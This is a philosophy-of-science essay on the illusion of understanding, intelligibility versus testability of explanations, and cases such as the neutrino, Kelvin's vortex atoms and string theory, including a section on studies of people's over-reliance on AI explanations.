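Can people tell from the inside whether they have this skill? The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that they always can, because nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, disagrees. Suppose you are in a café and see a woman's knee knock her table, so that her cup spills. To understand why it spilled, Grimm argues, you need three things:

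- an accurate mental map of what depends on what, in which the spill depends on the knee and not on the music;
- the ability to use the map to anticipate what would happen if something changed, for example if her knee had missed the table;
- a reliable way of having arrived at the map, since somebody who got it from reading animal entrails would not understand the spill even if it happened to be right.

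People cannot establish by reflection alone that their map is accurate or that its source is reliable. Reflection is also an unreliable test of whether they can use the map. They can imagine a change and see whether an answer comes to mind, but that answer may be wrong, and people often find that they lack answers they expected to have.

A few feelings are evidence about the world. Gervais (2017) discusses early research on how electric eels stun their prey, in which investigators treated similar bodily sensations as evidence about the mechanism. If an eel's shock feels like the shock from a charged jar, that is some reason to think the eel is electrical. But the eel causes that sensation, whereas the satisfaction of having explained the shock would be the same if the explanation were wrong.

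### Zips, locks and brain scans

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments on the feeling of understanding in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

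During the study, the participants rated their original understanding again, and their ratings fell. Ylikoski reports that many of them were shocked by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Their first study had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but they found the same pattern in further studies.

General overconfidence does not fully explain the illusion, because people judged their knowledge much better when Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts, such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures, such as how to cook pasta. People notice at once when they cannot name a capital, but they may use a zip for years without noticing that they cannot say what the slider does to the teeth. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people partly confuse knowing how to operate a device with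 knowing how its parts work together. Rozenblit and Keil also suggested that people seldom find out how well they can explain things because they rarely have to.

These experiments provide the evidence about explanations that Trout's argument needed. They also point to a remedy, since the participants discovered their mistake by trying to explain, which tests an ability.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues studied how people judge explanations that others give them. They described 18 psychological phenomena to participants, such as people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. A good explanation of this tendency was that people have trouble imagining a point of view different from their own. A bad one merely restated it by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know.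 Some participants also read that brain scans showed activity in a region involved in self-knowledge, a detail that added nothing to either explanation.

The participants rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3. The 81 people without training in neuroscience gave these average ratings:

| | Without the neuroscience | With the neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| **Good explanation** | 0.86 | 0.90 |
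| **Bad explanation** | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The irrelevant remark hardly changed the ratings of good explanations, but it made bad ones seem mildly satisfying. It also misled 22 students in a neuroscience course, even at the end of the semester, but not the 48 experts. Skill therefore seems to make the sense of understanding more reliable, though a semester of study was not enough.

The participants still preferred good explanations to bad ones, whether or not the explanations included neuroscience. Their sense of understanding tracked quality, though information that was impressive but irrelevant could distort it.

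### Do people require intelligibility?

These experiments test whether the feeling of understanding is reliable, not whether people treat intelligibility as a requirement for explanation. Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues tested the second question with 297 online workers in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*. Each participant read three short stories about a scientist who produces an account of something, such as how the brain gives rise to experiences of colour. Depending on the version, either specialists could understand the account or nobody ever could, because it was too complex or referred to properties that nobody could conceive of. The stories also varied in whether the account was accurate, only possibly accurate, or plausible at first and later shown to be false.

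Participants rated from −3 to +3 how far they agreed that the account was an explanation. Braverman and colleagues compared people who had taken at least five college science courses with people who had taken fewer. The average ratings included these:

| The account in the story | Fewer than five science courses | Five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible and accurate | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Intelligible and possibly accurate | 1.31 | 0.97 |
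| Intelligible, later shown false | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| A text too complex for anyone | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| A simulation too complex for anyone | −0.61 | −0.37 |
| A text about inconceivable properties | −0.86 | −1.10 |

People with less science training gave significantly lower ratings to explanations that nobody could understand and to explanations that turned out to be false. Among people with more training, whether an explanation turned out to be false made no statistically significant difference to its rating.

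That half is weakly supported. The trained group's average fell by about 0.7 points when the account was false, but only 22 to 32 of their responses were available for each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The first half is also weakly supported, because only one of the three unintelligible accounts, the one about inconceivable properties, scored significantly lower than the accurate one in this group. Braverman and colleagues were cautious about both results and acknowledged that their trained participants may not judge as professional scientists do.

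Calling something an explanation is also different from accepting it. A historian can say that Ptolemy explained the motions of the planets but that his explanation was wrong. The participants may have used the word in this way. If so, their answers show that intelligibility is part of what many people mean by "explanation", but not that they would accept an intelligible explanation that the evidence contradicts.

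Another comparison is relevant to Hu's proposal that explanations should be judged by what ideal scientists could understand. Some stories described an explanation that only beings with much better memories than humans could follow. The less trained group rated it significantly lower than an explanation that human specialists could follow, but the trained group did not. People who have studied more science may be more willing to accept an explanation that is too difficult for them, though this is also uncertain because the numbers were small.

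### Scientists have the same problem

Rozenblit and Keil tested people on everyday devices and systems. Scientists might be expected to do better in their own fields, but Ylikoski gives several reasons to doubt it:

- They have the same minds as everyone else, and little of their training is about judging explanations.
- Journals have detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion at the end.
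- Rozenblit and Keil's participants could compare their answers with an expert's. At the edge of knowledge, nobody has the correct answer to compare with.
- Scientists depend on specialists in other fields and cannot easily check how much those specialists understand.

Scientists can also confuse what Ylikoski calls the intelligibility of a theory with the intelligibility of the phenomenon. An economist may work for years to master a mathematical model and then be able to say at once what happens in it when a tax rises. That is a real skill, but to show that she understands the economy itself, she would have to predict it correctly, intervene in it successfully, or answer questions about why it behaves as it does.

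Ylikoski presented these points as hypotheses because he had found little research on scientists themselves. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil add a historical example. In the 1690s Isaac Newton had to decide which of three results with dice was the most probable. He calculated the answer correctly but had a false sense of why it was correct. The verbal reason he gave would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem, and anyone could have discovered this by trying it on one of them.

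Shiffrin and colleagues argue that accurate prediction makes the illusion of understanding worse, because people assume that a model that predicts well also explains. They use Canadian statistics from the 1970s to show how even simple numbers can mislead. Across the country, English-speaking families had more children on average than French-speaking ones (1.95 against 1.85), but French-speaking families had more both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces taken together (2.14 against 1.97). The national averages show the opposite because families of both languages were smaller in Quebec, where 85% of the French-speaking families lived. Someone who saw only the national averages could easily think of reasons why English speakers preferred larger families, even though the full figures do not show that preference.

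Ylikoski argues that scientists can guard against a false sense of understanding by making their explanations explicit, writing them down and letting other people criticise them, which is how science has improved on individual thinking. He finds Hempel's deductions useful for this, although he doesn't think an explanation has to be a deduction. Trying to write it as one forces scientists to say exactly what they are explaining and what they are taking for granted. For example, if the mercury's initial drop does not follow from what someone has written about the thermometer, they may notice that they have left out how slowly heat passes through glass. The method has limits, because a circular argument is a valid deduction and a vague term can hide a gap.

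Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends formal models and preregistration. When researchers preregister a study, they record the hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the results. This counters hindsight bias because they can no longer persuade themselves that they expected whatever happened. Both practices help people check whether they understand something without relying on how sure they feel.

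### Explanations from AI systems

AI systems now produce many explanations. Some come from a separate method that lists what most influenced a model's output, and language models write others to support their own answers. Whether these explanations correctly describe what happened inside the model is a separate question from how they affect readers.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied the second kind in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). Participants read a language model's answers, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence in each answer, participants became better at telling correct answers from incorrect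 ones.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Participants relied more on a language model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies. A smooth explanation of a wrong answer lacks the inconsistencies that would give a reader something to check. Newer models' answers are safer to accept because they are right more often, but this does not help people recognise the remaining errors.

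In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's outputs for new inputs. They found clear evidence of improvement in only two cases. LIME, a method that estimates how much each part of an input affected the output, helped when the inputs were tables of data. Showing people similar examples helped them predict how the output would change when the input did. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones helped.

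Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for Rozenblit and Keil's illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They gave people without technical training explanations of a model's individual predictions, first in a supervised study with 40 participants and then online with 107. The participants felt they understood how the model worked in general, but less so after the researchers tested them.

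People who can predict a model's outputs may also miss its mistakes. In experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Only some participants could see how the model worked. Those who could see the workings of a model that used only a few features of each apartment became better at predicting its outputs. But seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

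These people understood the model better in de Regt's sense, since they could use what they saw to work out what it would do, but that did not mean they understood apartment prices better. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch a model's errors should therefore test whether they catch them. Predicting the model's outputs is a different skill, and asking doctors whether they find its explanations helpful would measure neither skill.

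### Testing whether people understand

If finding a theory intelligible is an ability, other people can check whether someone has it. For example, a teacher can test whether a student finds the kinetic theory of gases intelligible by asking him to predict, without calculating, what will happen in a case he has not met, such as a sealed balloon moved to a cold room. If he says that the balloon will shrink because the slower molecules will push less on the rubber, he can reason with the theory. She would learn little from his saying only that the theory makes sense to him.

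Researchers can test whether an explanation gave people this ability by randomly giving it to some people and not to others, then comparing how well they handle new cases. The cases have to be well chosen, because the sailor with the barometer could predict more storms without understanding them. It would be better to ask him what happens when someone pumps the air out of the barometer's jar. Ylikoski and Grimm both connect understanding with such questions about what would happen if things were different.

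We can check someone's answers on a test of understanding against the theory or against the world. Huygens could have correctly answered questions about what Newton's theory implies, and a historian could do the same for phlogiston theory, but only correct answers about the world show that a theory helps someone understand the world.

De Regt is working with others on a benchmark for degrees of understanding in both people and machines, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt*. His account suits this project because it does not require the person or machine to have any particular experience. It also gives defenders of intelligibility a better answer to Hempel's complaint that understanding varies from person to person. Understanding could vary and still be tested without relying on people's own reports, just as eyesight can.

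## Explanations that cannot yet be tested

An examiner can find out whether a physicist understands a theory decades before anyone can find out whether the theory is correct. What people should do with the theory in the meantime depends partly on why nobody has tested it. There are four common reasons:

- **No test is possible, even in principle.** If someone says that a fever broke because of an influence that leaves no trace, no observation could count against it.
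- **The test is beyond present instruments.** Einstein predicted gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, in 1916. Nobody had an instrument sensitive enough to register one until 2015.
- **The theory is unfinished.** Its supporters have not worked it out far enough to say what anyone should observe.
- **Nobody has done the test yet.** Torricelli explained why pumps fail, but nobody tested his explanation on a mountain until 1648.

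Hempel called an explanation *potential* if it meets all the conditions for a sound one except perhaps truth. Untested theories can offer potential explanations, and so can discarded ones such as the phlogiston theory. An *explanation sketch* is less complete. It indicates roughly which laws and facts are relevant, but needs more detail before the explanandum follows. Hempel's example was a historian's claim that a revolution broke out because of growing discontent, which leaves open how much discontent it takes and of what kind. Hempel accepted sketches if they point to research that could answer such questions, but not appeals to a nation's destiny, which give researchers nothing to look for.

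A *how-possibly explanation* shows how something could have happened, but not that it did happen that way. The philosopher William Dray, who introduced the idea in 1957, described radio listeners who heard that a baseball player had caught a ball 20 feet above the ground. They could not see how this was possible until they learned that he had climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform. The ladder doesn't show that he had to catch the ball, since he could have climbed it and dropped the ball.

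Dray's listeners could at least find out that the player had used the ladder. Scientists often have no witness to the events they are trying to explain. In 1953 the chemist Stanley Miller passed sparks through a mixture of gases and obtained amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. He showed how amino acids could have formed on the early Earth, but not that they actually formed this way.

The two standards lead to these verdicts:

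| Why nobody has tested it | Deducibility and testability | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|
| No test is possible | Reject it | People may be able to reason with the theory on paper, but it gives them no understanding of the world |
| The test is beyond present instruments | Admit it as a potential explanation, but don't call it true | The theory can already be intelligible, but people should wait for evidence before they claim to understand the phenomenon |
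| The theory is unfinished | Treat it as a sketch and ask whether research could fill it out | Parts of the theory may already be intelligible |
| Nobody has done the test yet | Admit it as a potential explanation and do the test | The theory can already be intelligible, and the test will show whether it helps people understand the phenomenon |

An untested explanation may well be true. Torricelli's explanation was already correct before the climb, although people had less justification for saying so then.

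The verdict on impossible tests causes some trouble for de Regt, who requires an explanation to fit the observations. A theory that rules out no observation never conflicts with one, so in the weakest sense it fits them all. De Regt can still reject entelechy, because nobody can reason with it. But a theory could have many consequences that people can work out, none of them observable. To exclude such a theory, de Regt has to take "fit" to mean that some of the observations follow from it.

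### How untestable ideas become testable

Popper warned against rejecting every untestable idea, because some later become testable. He illustrated this with two conjectures about prime numbers.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone can check a given even number in a finite number of steps (28 is 5 + 23), and one failure would refute the conjecture. The twin-prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. No amount of searching could refute it, because even if someone checked a million numbers beyond one pair and found no other, the next pair could still lie further on.

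But suppose mathematicians proved that, for any number n above 5, if there is another pair of twin primes beyond n, the next one begins before 2n. Then searching from n to 2n and finding no pair would refute the twin-prime conjecture. The conjecture would have become testable because of the new proof, without any change in its wording.

Popper thought that atomism had changed in a similar way. In the fifth century BC, Leucippus and Democritus held that only atoms and empty space exist. If no one found any atoms, a supporter could always answer that they were too small to detect. This answer stopped working once the theory included an estimate of the size of molecules, such as Josef Loschmidt's 1865 calculation that air molecules are about a millionth of a millimetre across.

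Popper called ideas like early atomism *metaphysical research programmes*. Nobody can test them, but they suggest where to look and what sort of explanation would be satisfying. His other examples include Descartes's idea that bodies affect one another only by pushing, and Faraday and Maxwell's idea that continuous fields fill space. People can still criticise a programme by asking whether it has led to anything.

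Popper allowed scientists to dismiss an idea if they could find no way to examine it critically, but he thought doing so was risky. Galileo rejected the idea that the Moon affects the tides because it came from astrology, and Newton later showed that the Moon does affect them. Pursuing an untestable idea is risky too. The claim that some substance turns base metals into gold is untestable because there may always be a substance nobody has tried, and alchemists searched for such a substance for centuries.

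### The neutrino and the atom

In beta decay, an atomic nucleus changes into a different nucleus and emits an electron. The two nuclei have fixed energies, so if nothing else came out, every electron from a given substance should have the same energy. In 1914 James Chadwick found that the electrons' energies were spread over a wide range. Niels Bohr suspected that energy might not be conserved in single decays. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that a second particle, very light and without electric charge, leaves with the electron and takes some of the energy. Physicists now call it the neutrino.

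Pauli introduced this particle to solve one problem, and it looked almost impossible to find. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that neutrinos would pass through matter so easily that there was no practical way of observing them. They had not foreseen nuclear reactors, which produce neutrinos in enormous numbers. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines placed tanks of water and cadmium near a reactor in South Carolina and looked for a particular sequence of events:

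1. A neutrino (strictly an antineutrino) from the reactor strikes a proton in the water, and a neutron and a positron come out.
2. The positron almost immediately meets an electron, and the two vanish in a flash of gamma rays.
3. A few millionths of a second later, a cadmium nucleus absorbs the neutron and gives off a second flash.

They recorded about three of these double flashes an hour.

For 26 years, Pauli's explanation was a potential one whose most direct test physicists could not carry out. It rightly qualifies under the deductive account, because a particle that carries energy could in principle leave a trace somewhere. Physicists could also test it indirectly. If the electron and the neutrino share a fixed amount of energy, the electron's energy can take any value up to that amount but can never exceed it, and measurements in the 1930s showed such a limit. Physicists could see this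 consequence without calculating anything, so the explanation was also intelligible. A stricter rule that rejected any explanation nobody could test at the time would have excluded a correct one in 1934.

Atoms had to wait much longer. Even after Loschmidt's estimate, the physicist Ernst Mach and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald regarded atoms as at best a convenient fiction. In 1905 Einstein worked out how far a small grain should drift in water if moving molecules keep hitting it. If *x* is the distance it drifts in one direction in time *t*, the average of *x*² is

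*RTt*/(3π*ηrN*),

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *η* the viscosity of the water, *r* the radius of the grain and *N* the number of molecules in a standard amount of any substance. A grain a thousandth of a millimetre across should drift about six thousandths of a millimetre in a minute. In four minutes it should drift only twice as far, because the distance grows with the square root of the time.

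Physicists could measure everything in this formula except *N*, so each measurement of the drift gave a value for *N*. Perrin made such measurements with resin spheres from 1908 and obtained values between about 6 and 7 × 10²³. He found similar values by quite different methods, such as measuring how the spheres thin out with height, as air does. Ostwald then accepted that atoms exist, though Mach seems never to have been fully convinced.

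Democritus's atomism was hardly even an explanation sketch, since it included no laws from which anyone could work out what to measure. Yet people could reason with it a little, and see, for example, why water might dry up without being destroyed. Being able to reason with atomism made it a useful programme but did not show that atoms existed, because people could reason in the same way with other pictures of matter that turned out to be wrong.

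### Kelvin's vortex atoms

Lord Kelvin proposed one of those pictures. In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that a whirling ring in a perfect fluid, one without friction, would last for ever. In 1867 Kelvin, then William Thomson, watched a colleague's smoke rings bounce off one another. He concluded that atoms were vortex rings in the ether, a fluid that most physicists believed filled all space, and called Helmholtz's rings "the only true atoms".

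The theory seemed to explain a great deal. Atoms never wear out because the rings are permanent. Elements differ because a ring can form different knots, and no knot can turn into another. Atoms give out light of particular colours because the rings vibrate at particular rates. Sodium gives out two yellow colours very close together, so Kelvin suggested that its atom might be two rings linked like a chain. His friend Peter Guthrie Tait began to list all the possible knots, hoping to produce a table of the elements.

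This was an excellent theory by Kelvin's own standard, that to understand something is to have a mechanical model of it. It would also score well on de Regt's criterion, because Kelvin could work out many of its consequences in his head. But nobody managed to calculate the colours of sodium's light, or the weight of a single atom, from the motion of a ring. Kelvin could not prove that the knotted rings were stable, and he had no satisfactory account of gravity. He had given up the theory by the 1890s.

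No experiment had refuted Kelvin's vortex theory of the atom. It was testable in principle, since a calculated colour could have disagreed with the measured one, but the mathematics was too hard for anyone to calculate the colours. Under the deductive account, the theory would therefore always have counted as a sketch. That seems right, and it would have allowed Kelvin to keep working on it. Tait's lists of knots did turn out to be useful, as the beginning of mathematical knot theory.

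### String theory

Physicists describe gravity with general relativity and everything else with quantum theory, and they have not managed to combine the two. String theorists propose that particles are tiny vibrating strings. Different vibrations appear as different particles, and one has the properties a particle of gravity should have. The mathematics works only if space has more than three dimensions.

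According to the *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026), a proposal for NASA's research on the physics of the cosmos, the extra dimensions in the usual form of string theory are curled up at a size near 10⁻³³ centimetres, far too small for any experiment to probe directly. That is roughly a million billion times smaller than anything the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, can resolve. The theory is also still far from complete after decades of intense work, as the philosopher Richard Dawid acknowledges in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*.

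In 2014 the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk argued in the journal *Nature* that physicists were trying to exempt string theory from testing because it is elegant and explains so much. They proposed asking supporters what evidence would persuade them that the theory is wrong. If the answer is "none", they said, the theory isn't scientific. They feared that a weaker standard would make it harder to defend science against people who reject well-tested results.

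One of their targets was the physicist Sean Carroll, who had called falsifiability a "blunt instrument". Carroll would require a theory to be definite, meaning that it makes clear claims about how things are, and empirical, meaning that people judge it by how well it accounts for what they observe. He argued that string theory is definite because it has clear implications for what happens when particles collide with enough energy, whether or not anyone can build the accelerator. In a later essay, *Beyond Falsifiability*, he added that scientists may accept things they can never observe if these are part of the best explanation of what they do observe.

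Carroll is right that string theory passes Hempel and Oppenheim's R3, which requires only a test in principle. Ellis and Silk's objection is still reasonable for the tests people can actually do. The extra dimensions can curl up in an enormous number of ways (one common estimate is 10⁵⁰⁰), and each way leads to different particles and forces at the energies accelerators can reach. If every possible result at those energies fits some version of the theory, then none of those results can count against it, and it has the same fault as the explanation of the bombed town's surrender.

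In *How to Falsify String Theory at a Collider*, Baumgart, Christeas and colleagues (2024) tried to find a result that no version of string theory would fit. Particles that feel the weak nuclear force come in small families, such as the pair formed by the electron and its neutrino. In many string models, matter consists of strings with two free ends, which allows only small families. In one important class of models, the largest family physicists have obtained has four members. In models where they can obtain larger families, lighter particles in smaller families always appear too. If an accelerator produced a family of five or more members and no other new particles, all the known versions of string theory would be wrong.

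Such a family would leave an odd trace. Its electrically charged members are slightly heavier than its neutral one and soon decay into it. If the family has *n* members, Baumgart and colleagues give the average distance that the lightest charged ones travel, before allowing for their speed, as

44/(*n*² − 1) centimetres,

which is about 1.8 centimetres for a family of five. The detector would record a track that stops partway, because the neutral particle leaves none. From the Large Hadron Collider's searches for similar tracks, Baumgart and colleagues could exclude such families up to a mass of roughly 700 times that of a proton. A family of five that made up the universe's dark matter would have to be about 20 times heavier than that, but they expect experiments to explore much of the relevant range within a decade.

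This is a real test, because finding the family would be disastrous for string theory. Failing to find it would hardly support the theory, though, since most other theories do not include such a family either. The test also depends on a conjecture that no one will ever construct a version of string theory that contains a family of this kind by itself. Like the missing proof about twin primes, this conjecture would turn a search that might never end into one that could refute something.

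Observations of the sky have been less decisive. The *Ad Astra White Paper* reports that astronomers have timed gamma rays from distant explosions to see whether higher-energy light travels at a different speed, as it might if space has a fine structure. They have not found the simplest form of this effect, even at the level where many physicists expected it. In 2017 gravitational waves and gamma rays from two colliding neutron stars arrived almost together, so gravity and light travel at the same speed to within one part in 10¹⁵. But the timing of light limits extra dimensions only in models where they change how light travels. In *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, Wolchover (2026) uses the phrase "forever war" for the dispute over whether string theory describes the world.

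### Understanding a theory without space or time

In some theories of quantum gravity, space and time are not fundamental. This seems to make the theories impossible to picture, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can make sense of them. *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* (De Haro and de Regt, 2018) discusses a related argument between John Earman and Tim Maudlin. Earman claimed that, on one formulation of general relativity, no genuine physical quantity ever changes. Maudlin replied that this was "formally correct" and "completely crazy". Earman answered that people may have to retrain their intuitions.

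De Haro and de Regt side with Earman's general attitude. In their view, pictures in space and time are the tool that physicists most often use to reason with a theory, but they are not the only one. They describe three others that do the same work:

- **Approximation.** Some theories begin with nothing but tables of numbers. If the tables become infinitely large, a structure like space appears in the mathematics, and physicists can picture that.
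- **Similarity.** In *causal set theory* there are only events and an order among them. Physicists can reason about the order because it resembles the order of causes and effects.
- **Internal connections.** Once physicists know what some parts of a theory stand for, they can work out the role of the others from how they are connected.

These tools let physicists foresee a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation, so the theory meets de Regt's criterion for intelligibility. De Haro and de Regt mostly leave aside the separate question of understanding phenomena, because nobody has yet confirmed these theories by experiment, except in approximations where they agree with older theories.

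Their argument is effective against anyone who would reject a theory just because it cannot be pictured in space, but it gives no reason to believe the theory. At present, physicists can use these tools mostly to foresee the results of further mathematics, not of experiments, and Kelvin could foresee a good deal about vortex rings in the same way. The claim that theories without space and time "can provide scientific understanding" is best read as describing what they would provide if the evidence supported them.

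### The no-alternatives argument

Many string theorists trust their theory partly because people have looked hard for another that does as much and found none. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014) that this can be a good reason. If a theory has few alternatives, a search for one is more likely to fail, and scientists are more likely to have already found the right theory. A failed search therefore supports the theory indirectly.

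In this argument, the "right" theory is one that is *empirically adequate*, meaning it agrees with all past and future observations. An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the same data and make different predictions for future experiments. Two theories count as one if they make all the same predictions or differ only in a detail such as the value of a constant. Without these rules, anybody could produce endless alternatives by adding meaningless parts to a theory. Because theories with identical predictions count as one, the argument can support a theory's empirical adequacy but not its truth.

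The argument has five assumptions:

1. If people knew how many alternatives there are, the failed search would tell them nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make it more likely that the theory is adequate.
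5. People are unsure how many alternatives there are, and for at least two of the numbers they consider possible, the smaller one makes both a failed search and the theory's adequacy more likely.

Suppose, for example, that a physicist thinks it equally likely that there are few alternatives to a theory or many. If there are few, she thinks the theory has a 0.6 probability of being adequate and a search for alternatives has a 0.8 probability of failing. If there are many, she puts these probabilities at 0.1 and 0.2.

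- Before the search, the probability that the theory is adequate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.
- The probability that the search fails is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.
- If it does fail, the probability that there are few alternatives rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8.
- The probability that the theory is adequate is now 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Her confidence has gone up from 0.35 to 0.5 although nobody has tested the theory. The size of the increase is

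0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.15.

The two brackets show why the theorem holds. The result is positive as long as having few alternatives makes both adequacy and a failed search more likely. Dawid and colleagues proved that this remains true even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, provided the physicist isn't certain that there are.

A failed search may be only weak evidence for the theory. As Dawid and colleagues point out, scientists may also fail to find an alternative because the problem is too hard for them. Suppose the physicist thinks the problem is equally likely to be manageable, in which case the probabilities above apply, or so hard that a search fails 95% of the time however many alternatives there are. A failed search then raises the probability that the theory is adequate only from 0.35 to about 0.40, while it raises the probability that the problem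 is very hard from 0.5 to about 0.66.

In *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, Herzberg (2014) proved a more general version of the theorem that does not need the second assumption. This makes the theorem more secure without strengthening the support.

The result also depends on what the physicist believed at the start. If she thought there was only a 0.1 probability that few alternatives exist, a failed search would raise her confidence from 0.15 to about 0.25, again with the simpler set of probabilities. The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that the argument has a significant effect only if people start with implausible probabilities. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful field of research.

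In *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, van Basshuysen (2015) objected that the proof begs the question, because it can convince only people who already accept that something other than observation of a theory's subject can support the theory. An empiricist could, for instance, insist that there are always infinitely many alternatives. Dawid and colleagues call such a person dogmatic, but the empiricist's certainty is not obviously less reasonable than the physicist's even odds, since nobody can count theories that no one has thought of. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) identifies these unconceived alternatives as the argument's obvious weakness.

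Dawid accepts that the argument is not strong enough alone. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) he combines it with two others. One is that a theory gains support if it turns out to explain something its inventors were not trying to explain. The other, the *meta-inductive argument*, is that a lack of known alternatives is stronger evidence for a theory in a field where similar reasoning has worked before. His strongest example is the Higgs mechanism, by which particles acquire mass. From the 1980s particle physicists were confident in it because they could find no other explanation that fitted the data, and they discovered the Higgs particle in 2012.

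This is the most promising answer to the objection about starting probabilities, because people can check a track record. But the record has to include failures such as Kelvin's vortex atoms. Kelvin also thought he had found the only possible atoms, and his theory also seemed to explain things beyond its original purpose. Until someone tests string theory, it is hard to say whether it will succeed like the Higgs mechanism or fail like the vortex atoms. It extends the same kind of physics as the Higgs mechanism, which counts in its favour, but it concerns energies enormously higher than any at which that physics has succeeded.

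The argument also carries a practical danger, because it depends on a serious search for alternatives, and people who are convinced by it have less reason to keep searching. In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), the physicist Daniele Oriti therefore wants scientists to develop as many rival theories as they can. He notes that cautious scientists rarely claim that there is no alternative, and more often call a theory the best available or the only option left. In quantum gravity, smaller groups work on rivals to string theory, such as causal set theory. String theorists can say that there are no alternatives only by requiring a theory to cover the other forces too.

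Even if the whole argument is right, the physicist in the example ends up giving the theory a probability of 0.5. That is a reason to keep working on the theory, and perhaps to fund experiments, but not to accept its explanations.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch proposed in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning that changing its details would spoil its account of what it explains. People can apply this standard before any test and without counting the alternatives to a theory, which nobody can do.

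Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, retells Deutsch's main example, a Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad for part of every year. The myth is testable because it seems to imply that winter comes everywhere at once, which a trip to Australia would refute. But anyone could then repair it by changing what Demeter does when she is sad. They could also replace her with a different god without changing the myth's predictions about the seasons.

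The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year and then gets more direct light and longer days. When one hemisphere leans towards the Sun, the other leans away, so their seasons must be opposite. If Australia had winter in January, adjusting the tilt could not save the explanation.

Deutsch's standard that explanations should be hard to vary gives a reason to dismiss the theory that gravity will reverse at the end of next year, because any other future date would fit the evidence just as well. Deutsch distinguishes being hard to vary from being simple, since "Demeter did it" is very simple but also very easy to vary.

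String theory's basic equations contain no constants that physicists can adjust, but physicists can choose among many ways of curling up the extra dimensions. Supporters will point to the equations and critics to the choice, so a measure of how freely a theory can be adjusted would help.

Elton considered two measures. The first is how much someone can change a theory without changing its predictions. For a statistical model, this means finding the size of its *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that fit the data equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same death. Elton knows of no easy way to compute the set's size for large models. The second measure is how much someone must change a theory to make it fit new data, where less is better. Used alone, this measure would favour the story about the bombed town, which fits both surrender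 and defiance without any change. The second measure also relies on the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can calculate this length.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a formula, which they want to use for explanations of neural networks. They give an explanation *E* the score

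log(probability of the data if *E* is true) − complexity of *E*,

and call *E* hard to vary if it is at a local maximum, so that no small change would improve its score. Suppose an explanation takes 20 bits to write down and gives the data a probability of 1/1,024. With logarithms to base 2, its score is −10 − 20 = −30. Someone adds an exception that raises the probability to 1/256 but takes 6 more bits. The new score is −8 − 26 = −34, so the exception was not worth adding. The formula deals well with patches such as "Newton's laws hold for everything except Mercury", as long as the exception costs more than it gains.

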